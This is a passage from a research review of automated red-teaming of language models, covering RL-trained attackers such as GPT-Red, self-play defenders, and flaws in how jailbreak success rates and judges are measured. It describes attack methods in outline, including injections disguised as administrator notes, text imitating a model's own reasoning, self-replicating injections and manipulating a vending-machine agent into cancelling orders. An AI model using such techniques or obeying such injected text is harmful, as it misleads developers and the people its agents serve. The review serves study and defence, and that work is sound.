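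This means a weak judge may be good enough for a developer during the search, if a better one checks all the answers afterwards. But an outside attacker who wants instructions for a task they don't understand has to decide which of 25 answers to trust, and may be no better at that than a weak judge.

### Will human testers become ineffective?

Panfilov and colleagues forecast from their trend that attackers whose capability stays fixed, such as people, may become ineffective against future models. To place people on the curve, they assume that a human tester would score 0.898 on MMLU-Pro, which gives a capability gap of −0.77 against a target that scores 0.95.

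The predicted success rate is 51%, but an intercept of −0.79 would lower it to 11%. Uncertainty about this one parameter is therefore enough to change the prediction from a moderate decline to near failure.

The human score is a guess. It matches an estimate of how accurately specialists in each subject would answer the original MMLU, an easier test. A score of 0.85 would lower the prediction to 33%, and 0.93 would give 68%. A real tester who knew only a few of the subjects well might score 0.50, which would give 2%. An exam in subjects such as law and engineering also measures almost none of what people learn by practising jailbreaking.

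The curve does agree with one result for human testers, who broke GPT-4o on 98% of the HarmBench requests in the figures that Kritz and colleagues used. GPT-4o scores about 0.73 on MMLU-Pro, and the median line predicts 97% for an attacker that scores 0.898. This is weak support because the line predicts a rate near 100% for any attacker far ahead of its target. A useful test needs targets that score higher than people, but those scores are close to the benchmark's maximum, where small differences change the prediction a lot. Raising the target's score from 0.95 to 0.96 lowers the prediction for human testers from 51% to 41%. If the answer key were wrong on 5% of the questions, a model that knew everything would score about 0.95, and the measured gap would stop growing even as later models improved.

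Davies offers more direct evidence about human attackers, from a competition run with the company Gray Swan AI in which they attacked a range of models. More capable models were somewhat harder to break, as the forecast would suggest, but capability explained only about a tenth of the variation in resistance. Davies measured capability with GPQA, a science test, rather than MMLU-Pro.

In Davies's comparison within one model, the UK AI Security Institute needed about five hours to jailbreak the model on biological misuse and about ten minutes on other harmful topics. This thirtyfold difference is even harder to reconcile with a forecast based on capability alone, because the model's benchmark score and the testers were the same in both cases. Davies attributes the difference to targeted work by the developers, including separate classifiers that detect harmful conversations. The time needed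 also varied between different companies' latest models, from about 30 minutes to five hours.

Human attackers also improve. Davies reports that each time defenders made progress, his team developed more sophisticated attacks. Testers can share what works, use AI models to help them, and make far more than 25 attempts. A lower success rate within a fixed number of attempts may just mean that each jailbreak takes more work, not that testers can no longer find any.

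The forecast is probably right that unaided people will find it harder to test models, but wrong if it means that we can use benchmark scores to predict when such testers will stop being useful.

### Getting better at attacks without getting smarter

An attacker can also improve at jailbreaking without becoming more capable in general, which the curve cannot account for. *Jailbreak-R1* (2025) describes an attacker trained by reinforcement learning. After a little extra training against Llama-2-7B, its success rate on that target rose by 3.8%. Its success rate also rose against Qwen2.5-7B and Vicuna-7B, but fell by 4.3% against Llama-3-8B.

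These changes are small, but a single gap in general capability could hardly explain them, because extra training that simply made the attacker more or less capable should have moved all its success rates in the same direction. The training seems to have taught it to exploit weaknesses that only some targets share. Much larger efforts, such as OpenAI's *GPT-Red*, could move an attacker further from the curve.

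Attackers can also make up for lower capability by using more computation. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, Mckenzie and Hollinsworth found that success rates rose smoothly with the computation attackers used, even against models that had received adversarial training, meaning training on examples of attacks. For every model they studied, attackers gained more from extra computation than defenders did from extra adversarial training. But they also found that larger models with this training might give defenders the advantage in the long run. This is consistent with Panfilov and colleagues' forecast, but the long-run advantage depends on developers continuing to train their models against attacks, because general capability alone would not provide it.

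### Frontier models in 2026

The targets in the capability-gap study are now old. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) tested three much newer models with an automated attacker and 7,826 harmful requests. A panel of judges confirmed 1,315 harmful answers from Opus 4.8, 620 from Fable 5 and 1,282 from Fable 5.1.

The newer Fable 5.1 gave about twice as many harmful answers as Fable 5, but these results don't show whether targets get harder to break as they improve, because the researchers tested the two models differently. They used a different attacker model for Fable 5.1, and if that attacker was more capable, the capability-gap curve would predict a higher success rate. They also ran only part of one iterative attack on Fable 5, so its total is too low.

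The study also found that nearly all the confirmed jailbreaks came from attacks that rewrote the prompt after a refusal, usually within the first one or two revisions, much as PAIR's had in 2023. So an attacker model could still break some of the strongest public models without a human expert or a long search. The target models differed mainly in how well they resisted persuasion, and PAP was the most effective method against Fable 5.1. This gives some support to Panfilov and colleagues' emphasis on persuasion, although the finding concerns the target's weakness to persuasion rather than the attacker's skill at it.

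Human testers also remain useful. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) used 28 effective jailbreaks to study how well models perform once jailbroken. Most came from experienced human testers who had been attacking safeguards on deployed systems, some through Anthropic's bug bounty programme and others at the British and American government institutes. The researchers selected these jailbreaks, so the collection can't show how often human testers fail or how long they took. Testing whether people are falling behind would require giving the same testers the same number of hours against several generations of models, and running automated attackers of known capability alongside them.

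## Attackers trained by reinforcement learning (2026)

PAIR's attacker starts every stream with an empty history, so nothing it learns on one goal carries over to the next. Reinforcement learning retains what the attacker learns by updating its weights. The attacker writes many attempts, a judge scores them, and the update makes high-scoring attempts more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

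Perez and colleagues trained an attacker with reinforcement learning in 2022, and 78% of its questions ended up containing the same word. If a question about medals gets the target to write "purple", for example, the attacker is rewarded and asks about medals more often, until it asks about nothing else. Its success rate is then high, but the developer learns about only one weakness.

In 2024, OpenAI wrote that automated attackers still often repeated known strategies or produced new attacks that did not work. Its paper *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) applied new training techniques to both jailbreaks and prompt injections, and used a language model to brainstorm the attacker's goals. By December 2025, the company was using reinforcement learning to search for weaknesses in its browser agent, according to its *Continuously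 hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025).

### Self-play in GPT-Red

OpenAI announced GPT-Red, an internal attacker, in July 2026. *GPT-Red* describes training by self-play, in which an attacker and a defender (the target model) learn at the same time, each against the other. OpenAI started the attacker from the weights of GPT-5.5, its best model at the time. The training used about as much computation as the reinforcement learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model, making it the largest safety training run that any developer has documented.

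The argument for training both attacker and defender is that a defender trained on a fixed collection of attacks soon learns to recognise them but stays vulnerable to others. An attacker that is also learning has to find new attacks whenever the old ones stop working.

Each round of training has six steps:

1. The program picks a task, a defender, a goal for the attacker and the one place where the attacker may insert text.
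2. The attacker drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, studies the result and revises the draft, often many times.
3. The attacker submits its final version, and the program checks that it follows the rules. An invalid attack earns nothing.
4. The program inserts the attack and lets the defender continue its task from that point.
5. The attacker earns a reward if it achieved its goal. The defender earns a reward for resisting the attack and completing the original task.
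6. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

Suppose a defender is filling in a paint catalogue from a supplier's file, and its developer has told it never to write "purple". The attacker can edit one paragraph of the file. In its first trial, it adds a plain instruction to use the word, which the defender ignores. It then disguises the paragraph as a note from the catalogue's administrator, and the defender writes "purple". After the training update, the defender is a little less likely to follow such notes.

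The defender has to finish the catalogue as well as avoid the word, because if it were rewarded only for avoiding the word, it could learn to leave every page blank.

GPT-Red makes its trial queries through a tool and also has a terminal, so it can write a program that tests many versions of an attack at once. In one case, it found a secret four-digit PIN by narrowing down the possible numbers over a series of queries. Fourteen yes-or-no answers are enough to identify one PIN among the 10,000 possibilities.

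OpenAI separately measured the effect of repeated queries, using an attacker with fixed weights and no safety training. With the same number of queries, revising an attack in sequence worked better than making independent attempts, and the advantage grew with the number of queries. PAIR's short streams had shown no such advantage, but OpenAI's attacker was far more capable than Vicuna, PAIR's attacker, and could probably keep learning from earlier attempts for longer.

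### Which attacks count as valid

Reinforcement learning rewards any attack that scores well, including attacks no real attacker could carry out. In the catalogue example, the attacker could delete the developer's rule. OpenAI therefore lets GPT-Red change only material an outsider might control, such as one search result, the body of an email or a few unimportant files. Programs and language models then reject attacks that break these restrictions. For instance, an edited tool response may have to keep the tool's normal format.

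Jailbreak training has two further filters. One rejects an attack that already contains the forbidden content and asks only for a superficial change, such as a translation. Without it, the attacker could write "purple" and ask the defender to put it in capitals, which would count as a success but give the attacker nothing new. The other rejects messages that do not look like a plausible conversation with a user.

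OpenAI judged by inspection that these checks were highly effective, but it gives no error rate. Some doubtful successes still get through. In one published example, the rules forbid symbols and pictograms, and the attacker only asks for a reply in Chinese. The program that checks the reply counts the Chinese characters as forbidden symbols. Most people would blame the rule or the checker, not the defender. OpenAI says its trained attackers commonly exploit such ambiguous cases, and one of its tests for GPT-5.6 consists of them.

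### One defender or many

In OpenAI's preliminary experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. This is expected, since an attacker facing one opponent earns the most reward by repeating whatever works best.

An attacker gains less from repeating one trick when it faces several defenders. Suppose three defenders must all avoid saying "purple". A question about medals works only on the first, role play only on the second, and a question about Prince's albums only on the third. An attacker that always uses the same trick succeeds a third of the time, while one that tries all three before submitting can succeed every time. It needs the trial queries to find out which weakness the current defender has.

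OpenAI checked for this with an early version of GPT-Red that had trained against nine defenders with fixed weights. OpenAI replayed the attacks that had worked on each defender against the other eight. Some failed, so the attacker had found weaknesses specific to particular models. This is reasonable evidence for using many defenders, but the paper reports no matching test of an attacker trained on one defender. The evidence that the finished GPT-Red produces varied attacks comes from reading them, not from a diversity score.

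Training the defender at the same time also seems to help. When OpenAI trained only the attacker, the attacker did well against the defender used in training but worse against others, and its attacks were more likely to become repetitive.

### GPT-Red compared with people and with GPT-5.5

OpenAI tested GPT-Red on scenarios from a 2025 public competition in which people hid instructions in material that an AI agent would read. The scenarios and goals differed from those in GPT-Red's training. According to the *GPT-Red* announcement, the model succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for the human testers.

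Much of that gap comes from the trial queries. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the human testers when it had to write an attack without access to the defender, and much better when it could query the defender first. GPT-Red did better still, even when both made the same number of queries. GPT-Red was trained from GPT-5.5, so their general capabilities should be about equal, and the capability-gap curve would predict similar results for them. The difference between their results is therefore the best measure of what the training added.

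The human success rate is harder to interpret because the competition also asked people to hide the attack from the agent's user. This would have lowered their rate relative to GPT-Red's if OpenAI did not hold GPT-Red to the same condition. OpenAI also notes that people may find scenarios or kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not.

In a second test, GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 each tried to make a coding agent leak data in ten new scenarios. Over three runs, the two made similar progress on the easy scenarios, but GPT-5.5 stalled on the harder ones while GPT-Red kept finding successful attacks.

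OpenAI also tried GPT-Red on an AI agent from the company Andon Labs that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red practised on a simulation and then attacked the live agent. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, to order an item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and to cancel another customer's order. The attack included invented data that made the message seem to come from a trusted administrator. An outsider without such an accurate simulation would have had a harder time.

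### What the attacks did for GPT-5.6

OpenAI then included GPT-Red's attacks in GPT-5.6's training. Some of OpenAI's tests use direct prompt injections, in which a user's message tries to override the developer's rules, and the others use indirect ones, hidden in material that the model reads.

| Test of GPT-5.6 | Result |
|---|---|
| Direct injections by GPT-Red | 0.05% succeeded |
| Direct injections that imitate the model's own reasoning | 4.1% succeeded, compared with 94.8% on GPT-5.1 |
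| Indirect injections from attacks, datasets and a domain left out of training | Between just over 50% and 89% resisted |
| GPT-Red attacking in the competition scenarios | Under 4% succeeded |
| Human attacks from the competition | None succeeded, after correction of one grading error |

Reasoning can help a target notice an attack, but the attack in the second row is possible only because the target reasons before it answers. GPT-Red learned to write text resembling a reasoning trace, which the target then treated as its own earlier reasoning. In the catalogue example, the supplier's file might contain what looks like the agent's own conclusion that the rule about "purple" does not apply.

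The third row shows the most demanding test. OpenAI ranked GPT-Red's attacks by how often they worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. It also left one dataset from each domain, and all of agentic coding, out of training. The improvement carried over to attacks and tasks that GPT-5.6 had not trained on, but nearly half of the attacks still worked on the hardest of these tests.

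The competition figures of 84% and under 4% are not directly comparable, because the first is a share of scenarios and the second is an average over attempts. GPT-5.6 also differs from GPT-5.1 in much more than its training on GPT-Red's attacks. OpenAI had used weaker attackers of the same kind on several models in between, starting with GPT-5.2 according to the paper, or GPT-5.3 according to the announcement.

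OpenAI added figures to GPT-5.6's system card in August. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports average success rates for indirect injections of 3.77% on the Sol version, 3.32% on Terra and 2.94% on Luna. Sol's rate is about 75 times its rate for direct injections. An agent that reads email and web pages is therefore still much more exposed than a chatbot that only talks to its user. OpenAI ran the competition scenarios without the additional safeguards used in deployment, so the rates in real use should be lower.

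OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6's general capabilities were unaffected and that it did well on tests for unnecessary refusals, so its resistance does not seem to come from refusing more often.

### Refusal jailbreaks

Nearly all of GPT-Red's published results concern prompt injection, but it also trained on single-turn and multi-turn jailbreaks. A judge scored how close each of the defender's answers came to a maximally harmful one. As the score rose, the attacker's reward increased and the defender's decreased. The defender could keep the score low by refusing or by helping only with the safe part of the request.

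The paper does not report how often GPT-Red succeeds at these jailbreaks or how often GPT-5.6 resists them. It states that GPT-Red has been trained less on jailbreaks, multi-turn attacks and images than on its other tasks.

Results on prompt injection are a poor guide to how well models handle harmful requests. In a prompt injection, the developer's rule is usually in the model's context, and a program can often check whether the model broke it. With a harmful request, the model has to judge how much help is too much. Wu and colleagues found that extra reasoning helped open models resist injections but hardly helped them with harmful requests.

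OpenAI used automated attacks to improve GPT-5.6's defences against jailbreaks. In a post about its next model, it wrote that intensive automated red teaming had found universal jailbreaks, and that it had improved the coverage of its cybersecurity safeguards in response. If AI Frontiers is right that someone has since found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, the red teaming evidently missed at least one.

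Academic research provides better evidence that self-play can work for refusals. In *TriPlay-RL*, Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker, a defender and a judge in turn, starting from 200 harmful requests and nine ways of disguising them. The attacker earned rewards for breaking several models and for keeping the meaning of the original request. It lost points if a successful attack resembled earlier ones in wording or meaning. The defender earned 1 point for a safe and helpful answer, 0 for a plain refusal and −1 for an unsafe answer.

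With 14-billion-parameter models, the attacker's success rate rose from 21.8% to 67.8% against Qwen3-8B and from 60% to 90% against an Nvidia model. The defender became harder to attack, with the success rate against it falling from 31.5% to 4.6% on JailbreakBench, while its scores on mathematics, science and coding changed little. These defender tests used existing benchmarks, so they do not measure how well the defender would resist a new attacker trained to break it.

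### Goals that the attacker has not seen

GPT-Red's developers want an attacker that can take on any new goal. In April 2026, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues at Nvidia tested how well a much smaller model could do this in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*. They started with Qwen3-8B, an open model with ordinary safety training.

A user describes the goal in plain language. A larger model turns the description into specific examples, suggests ways to disguise the request and writes a scoring guide for a judge. The attacker is then trained by reinforcement learning to write attacks, and receives a reward of 1 for a success, 0 for a failure and −0.2 for an answer in the wrong format. A new goal, such as "get the target to write purple", requires only a new description. The researchers kept some goals out of training and scored them with separate programs, most of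 which search the target's answer for a particular pattern.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Goals used in training | 33.9% | 85% |
| New goals | 20.9% | 29.4% |

The training improved results by 8.5 points on new goals, compared with 51 on familiar ones. Another version of the attacker reached 37.8% on the new goals, but 29.4% is the fairer figure because the researchers chose the version that achieved it using only its results on familiar goals. Some new goals were impossible to achieve because the larger model had changed them so much in its examples that the attacker was pursuing something different from what the scoring program checked for.

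The study found that attackers can overfit to their training goals as well as to defenders. Success on some new goals peaked early and then declined, while success on familiar ones kept rising. The attacks became slightly less varied than those of the untrained model. An extra reward for variety sometimes improved variety and success on new goals, but it made training unstable, and some runs collapsed completely.

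Qwen3-8B became an effective attacker despite its safety training. Anyone with an open model and enough computing power can therefore train away its reluctance to attack other models, instead of jailbreaking it or choosing a model with few safeguards.

### Learning which strategy to try

Two papers from October apply reinforcement learning on a much smaller scale. In *TRAP*, Mirbagheri and Sadeghzadeh (2026) use it to train the choice of strategy and leave the writing to a separate module. They organise known jailbreak methods into a tree of 164 specific strategies under 11 main branches, such as role play and social engineering.

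For each attempt, TRAP follows a path from the root to one tip, and numbers at each fork set the probability of taking each branch. The judge scores the target's answer, and TRAP adjusts the numbers along the whole path, so a success with one kind of role play also makes other kinds more likely. The adjusted numbers carry over to the next goal. If role play got a target to write "purple", TRAP is more likely to try it for "orange". TAP instead builds a new tree of prompts for each goal and then discards it.

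TRAP had up to ten attempts at each request in AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests. It succeeded more often than PAIR, TAP and two other methods on six of seven targets, with success rates from 45.6% to 97.9% on those six. But each method ran with its own settings, so some of the difference may come from unequal budgets. The judge used to train TRAP also decided which attacks had succeeded, and it required a score of only 7 out of 10, while the judges built into PAIR and TAP require a 10. Like Rainbow Teaming, TRAP can't choose a strategy that is missing from its list.

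### Updating the attacker during the attack

*Red-TTT* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains the attacker while it is attacking a single behaviour. The attacker writes a group of prompts, the target answers them, and the program scores the answers and updates the attacker before it writes the next group. The updates change only a small set of added weights, which the program resets before the next behaviour.

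Two features make it possible to learn from only 120 prompts. First, the reward gives credit for partial compliance, since a simple yes or no would nearly always be no on a difficult behaviour. Second, the update concentrates on the best prompts, because an attack needs only one success. In a group of $n$ prompts, prompt $i$ with reward $r_i$ gets the weight

$$A_i = \frac{e^{\beta r_i}}{\sum_{j} e^{\beta r_j}} - \frac{1}{n}.$$

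A positive weight makes a prompt more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. A larger $\beta$ favours the top prompt more strongly, and the program raises $\beta$ as the attack goes on.

Suppose four attempts to get the target to say "purple" receive rewards of 0, 0, 1 and 2. In the third attempt, the target described the colour without naming it. The usual method compares each reward with the group's average and gives the last two prompts weights of +0.30 and +1.51, so both become more likely. With $\beta = 2$, the formula gives them weights of −0.13 and +0.60, so only the best prompt becomes more likely.

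Hu and colleagues compared this with the same attackers using fixed weights and the same budget of 120 prompts per behaviour. The table averages the results for three attackers, including the trained model from *Jailbreak-R1*.

| Target | PAIR | TAP | Independent attempts, fixed weights | Red-TTT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 13.0% | 8.5% | 63.5% | 76.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 9.7% | 5.2% | 42.8% | 63.2% |
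| GPT-4.1 mini | 14.0% | 24.5% | 70.2% | 86.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 18.3% | 20.7% | 47.2% | 63.7% |

Across the four targets, updating the attacker's weights raised the average success rate from 55.9% to 72.4%. The rate rose in all 12 combinations of attacker and target, by between 9 and 23 percentage points. In the one combination where this was measured, the fixed attacker needed about 17 times as many attempts, or roughly 2,000 per behaviour, to match the updated attacker's success rate.

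Hu and colleagues' results for PAIR and TAP are suspiciously low. Sabbaghi and colleagues measured success rates of 66% and 76% for the two methods on the same Llama model, with Mixtral as the attacker. Hu and colleagues used a smaller attacker and a stricter definition of success, but neither difference explains why revising prompts should do so much worse than making independent attempts with the same attacker. The comparison with fixed weights is sound, but the conclusion that an attacker learns more from updating its weights than from seeing its earlier attempts needs a better test.

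The gain also depends on getting many details right. On the one combination the researchers examined closely, Red-TTT succeeded 66% of the time and the fixed attacker 49%. Most changes to a single component of Red-TTT, including a return to the usual weighting, lowered its rate to between 46% and 50%. The reward used the same HarmBench classifier as the final scoring, which might have inflated the results, but Red-TTT kept its lead when a separate judge rescored some of the answers.

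Red-TTT needs only the target's ordinary answers, an open attacker model and the hardware to update it. A developer that tests only with fixed attackers may therefore underestimate what a determined outsider can do with the same number of queries.

### Adaptive attackers in system cards

The three largest American developers have all worked on automated attackers, but they differ in what they publish. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, after GPT-Red's announcement. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol to jailbreaks and prompt injections, and mentions new rounds of testing with the company's latest internal attackers. It gives no success rates for either type of attack.

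Anthropic relies partly on an outside company, Gray Swan. *Gray Swan*, a page of notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes the company's tool Shade as an adaptive attacker that gets up to 200 attempts. A related page, *Section 8*, gives Shade's success rate in coding tasks as 0.0% when the model used extended reasoning and 0.03% for a single attempt when it did not. Gray Swan and Anthropic found and corrected grading errors in a separate Gray Swan benchmark, so even specialist tests depend on how accurately the judge grades. Anthropic later reported that Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a Gray Swan benchmark for prompt injection.

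These results, like those for OpenAI's models, provide little information about refusals. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models did.

Earlier cards also differed in detail. VentureBeat noted that Anthropic published separate success rates for four kinds of agent, while OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2 did not break rates down by kind of agent or show how they changed with repeated attempts. *GPT-Red* cites a 2025 paper on defending Google's Gemini among earlier work in which attackers were either prompted or trained on narrow goals.

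### Do attacker and defender keep improving each other?

OpenAI describes self-play as a flywheel in which a stronger defender gives the attacker more to learn from, and a stronger attacker makes the next defender more robust. There is good evidence for this within a single training run. In a controlled experiment with a smaller defender, later versions of the attacker were better at breaking nearly every version of the defender. The defender became almost steadily more resistant to separate test attacks, and ended up more robust than defenders trained against an attacker with fixed weights.

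GPT-Red's attacks made GPT-5.6 more robust, but OpenAI has not published how often a new attacker trained against GPT-5.6 would succeed. A new attacker can succeed where the old attacks fail. In Rainbow Teaming, the retrained target resisted nearly all the old prompts but not a new search. In the competition scenarios, GPT-Red could at least adapt its attacks to GPT-5.6, so the figure of under 4% is more convincing than the 0.05%, although GPT-Red's weights still reflected what had worked on older models.

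GPT-Red has continued to find new kinds of attack. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI disclosed prompt injections that spread like a computer worm. In simulations, an agent that read one copied it into its own emails and files, where other agents could pick it up. OpenAI plans to train future models against these injections. The episode fits the idea of a flywheel, but it doesn't show whether defenders are catching up.

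OpenAI also built the attacker, the scenarios, the checks and the defender, and it decides which results to publish. It keeps GPT-Red private because a released copy would help real attackers, but this prevents anyone else from repeating the tests. The attacker and the defenders come largely from one family of models, so they may share blind spots. OpenAI cautions in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* that finding no failures in its alignment tests does not establish reliability in other settings, and the same is true of tests with an automated attacker.

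A developer's own test can also be harsher than an outsider's. GPT-Red often sees the defender's token probabilities and every action the defender takes, which makes it less of a concern that OpenAI might have gone easy on its own model. The main weakness of the evidence is that OpenAI has published results from only one highly trained attacker, and GPT-5.6 had trained on that attacker's attacks.

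Outside researchers could test, without GPT-Red, whether GPT-5.6's robustness extends beyond the attacks that OpenAI trained it to resist. They could train a new attacker separately against GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.6, with the same budget for each, and compare the success rates. Methods such as Red-TTT already make this possible with ordinary access to both models. If the new attacker also did far worse against GPT-5.6, the robustness would not be limited to those attacks.

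## What the published success rates measure

Sabbaghi and colleagues measured a 66% success rate for PAIR on Llama-3-8B, while Hu and colleagues, who used a smaller attacker and a stricter definition of success, measured 13%. That gap is wider than most gaps that papers report between rival methods, so a ranking built from the rates in several papers would mostly reflect differences in test conditions.

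Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that two success rates can be compared only if both describe the same quantity and each measures it accurately. They illustrate the first condition with a drug trial. If researchers counted survivors after two years on a new drug and after three years on the old one, the new drug could look better even if it had no effect. Papers on jailbreaks make the same mistake when they compare success rates based on different numbers of attempts.

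### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, whatever happened before. The attack fails only if all $N$ attempts fail, so

$$P(\text{at least one success}) = 1-(1-p)^N.$$

If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of success, the attack succeeds 23% of the time with five attempts, 72% with 25 and 99% with 90, which is PAIR's usual limit. The rate rises because there are more attempts, even though the prompts are no better. Hagendorff and colleagues' 97.14% success rate is also higher than it would be with one conversation per request, because they ran 36.

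Chouldechova and colleagues found a clear example in a 2023 paper on Generation Exploitation, a method that leaves the request unchanged and varies how randomly the target picks its words. The paper reported a success rate of 89% on a Llama 2 model, compared with 31% for GCG. But GCG got one answer per request, while Generation Exploitation got 392 and submitted the most promising one to the judge. If each answer had only a 1% chance of success, at least one of the 392 would succeed 98% of the time.

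One control is to send the plain request as many times as the attack sends its own prompts. Chouldechova and colleagues did this with 160 requests from an earlier comparison of 17 jailbreaks. They sent each request 50 times to Llama 2 7B, with very random sampling, and got at least one successful answer for 83% of them. The best of the 17 jailbreaks had scored 88% on that model with about as many attempts, and most of the others had scored below 60%.

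The two studies used different judges, so the 83% and the 88% are only roughly comparable. Many of the 160 requests were also barely harmful. One asked how paid subscriptions to adult websites work, and Chouldechova and colleagues considered only one of the ten requests on political activities a clear violation of OpenAI's policy. Such requests inflate the success rate of every method, including plain repetition.

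In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran a similar control with 50 requests that were more plainly harmful. Llama 2 answered none of them when asked once. When asked each request 100 times, it gave at least one useful answer to 50% of them according to an automated judge, and to about 42% according to one researcher's informal reading.

They also showed that the number of attempts can decide which attack looks better. On Vicuna, a method that keeps rephrasing the request succeeded on 64% of requests with five parallel searches, while DeepInception, a fixed science-fiction template, succeeded on 32% with one answer. When the researchers cut the first method to a single search and gave DeepInception five answers, the first method's rate fell to 16% and DeepInception's rose to 66%. Both methods could now get at most five answers per request, but the test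 was still not neutral because the rephrasing method had lost four of its five starting points.

### Why real attempts are not independent

The formula assumes that every request is equally hard and that no attempt affects another, but neither is true in practice. The table below shows the effect of unequal difficulty. In every row, a single attempt succeeds 5% of the time on average.

| Chance of success per attempt | Requests broken within 25 attempts |
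|---|---|
| 5% on every request | 72% |
| 10% on half of the requests, 0% on the rest | 46% |
| 50% on a tenth of the requests, 0% on the rest | 10% |

The formula overestimates the success rate when applied to an average, because further attempts on a request that the attack has already broken add no successes.

Chouldechova and colleagues saw this when they changed the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks each token. Except at the highest temperatures, the average success rate of a single attempt stayed near 20%. The success rate over 49 attempts rose because a higher temperature gave a small chance of success to requests that previously had almost none. It also lowered the chance for many other requests.

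Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, studied the same effect in data from Best-of-N, which tries random variations of a prompt. For each of 159 HarmBench prompts, the chance that every attempt would fail shrank exponentially, as the formula predicts. The average over all the prompts improved much more slowly, following

$$-\log(\mathrm{ASR@}N) \approx aN^{-b},$$

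where $a$ and $b$ depend on the target. When the success rate is high, the left side is roughly the share of requests still unbroken. If $b$ were 0.5, halving that share would take four times as many attempts. Schaeffer and colleagues traced the slow improvement to a small group of very hard prompts. Llama 3 8B improved faster than this curve, because Best-of-N broke it on every prompt within the limit and left no hard group.

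*Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that success rates follow a clean curve of this kind, so extrapolating from a hundred attempts to a thousand is risky. Readers can check the extrapolation if researchers publish the number of successes for each request, not just the average.

Attempts counted separately can also be near-repeats of one another. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) describes a test that sent the same prompt 100 times to a target at temperature zero, so the answers differed only because of small irregularities in how the computer processed them. The paper recommends reporting the number of distinct answers to each request divided by the number of attempts.

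In a PAIR stream, the attacker model writes each prompt in response to the last refusal, so the chance of success changes from one attempt to the next, and a single $p$ can't describe it.

### How judges err

Each extra answer also gives the judge another chance to make a mistake. Chao and colleagues changed PAIR's judge for this reason, but judges still disagree widely. Nguyen and colleagues used three judges to score eight attacks on three small open models. One attack translated each request into four languages that are rare in training data. Its success rate was 96.0% under a keyword rule that looks for refusal phrases, 62.7% under a trained classifier and 2.7% under a language model that scored how specific and convincing each answer was. The attack ranked first of the eight under the first two judges and last under the third.

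This is mostly because Vicuna did nothing but translate the request back into English in 31 of its 50 final answers. Such an answer contains no refusal, so the keyword rule counts it as a jailbreak.

Neither judge is always stricter than the other, so readers can't simply adjust for the difference. The classifier gave DeepInception a success rate of 0% and the language model gave it 37.3%, but for translation the classifier gave the higher rate.

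Using the same judge throughout doesn't guarantee a fair comparison either. Suppose that a target's true success rate is $\alpha$, and that the judge recognises a share $t$ of real jailbreaks and wrongly flags a share $f$ of harmless answers. The expected measured rate for single attempts is

$$t\alpha + f(1-\alpha).$$

In a hypothetical example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two targets both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from each. The measured rates are still 46% and 60%, because $t$ and $f$ are 76% and 16% for the first target but 90% and 30% for the second. An earlier study found that judges often mistook Claude 2.1's distinctive way of answering safely for compliance. Researchers should therefore report a judge's errors separately for each target, but few do.

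*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four common automated judges with people's labels on 6,642 answers and concluded that the judges did only slightly better than chance. However, people labelled only answers that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, and the main test used equal numbers of correct and incorrect flags. This selection left out plain refusals, which are easy to judge, so judges should do much better on a typical set of answers.

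But a success rate counts only the flagged answers. The same paper found that many of the apparent successes of Best-of-N in particular were false positives, because it made up to 10,000 attempts per request. One of the paper's remedies is to collect several flagged answers for each request instead of stopping at the first. If half of all flags were wrong and the errors were independent, five flagged answers would include at least one genuine success 97% of the time.

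### Forbidden answers that help nobody

A jailbroken target can comply with a forbidden request and still give a useless answer. Suppose a developer forbids a target to explain how to mix purple paint, and the jailbroken target says to mix green and yellow. A judge that checks only for compliance will count this as a success, even though green and yellow make lime green.

Souly, Lu and colleagues noticed the problem when they tried to reproduce an attack that translated requests into Scots Gaelic (*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, 2024). The original paper reported a 43% success rate on GPT-4 and printed the start of an alarming answer. In the reproduction, the full answers were mostly vacuous or incoherent.

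They responded with StrongREJECT, a set of 313 forbidden requests with checkable answers and a judge that scores usefulness:

$$\text{score} = (1-\text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific}+\text{convincing}}{2}.$$

The first term is 0 if the model refuses and 1 otherwise. The judge's two ratings run from 0 to 1 after rescaling. The paint answer might get 1 for being specific and 0 for being convincing, which gives a score of 0.5.

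To test the judge, Souly and colleagues had five people rate 1,361 answers on the same scale. Compared with their ratings, a keyword rule scored the answers 0.48 too high on average, and PAIR's grading instruction scored them 0.15 too high. StrongREJECT and HarmBench's classifier were both within about 0.01. Under StrongREJECT, most of the 37 jailbreaks tested did much worse than their inventors had reported, and PAIR and PAP did best.

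A StrongREJECT average is not an attack success rate. An average of 0.5 could mean that half of the answers were perfect and the rest scored zero, or that all of them were mediocre, and the difference would matter to an attacker.

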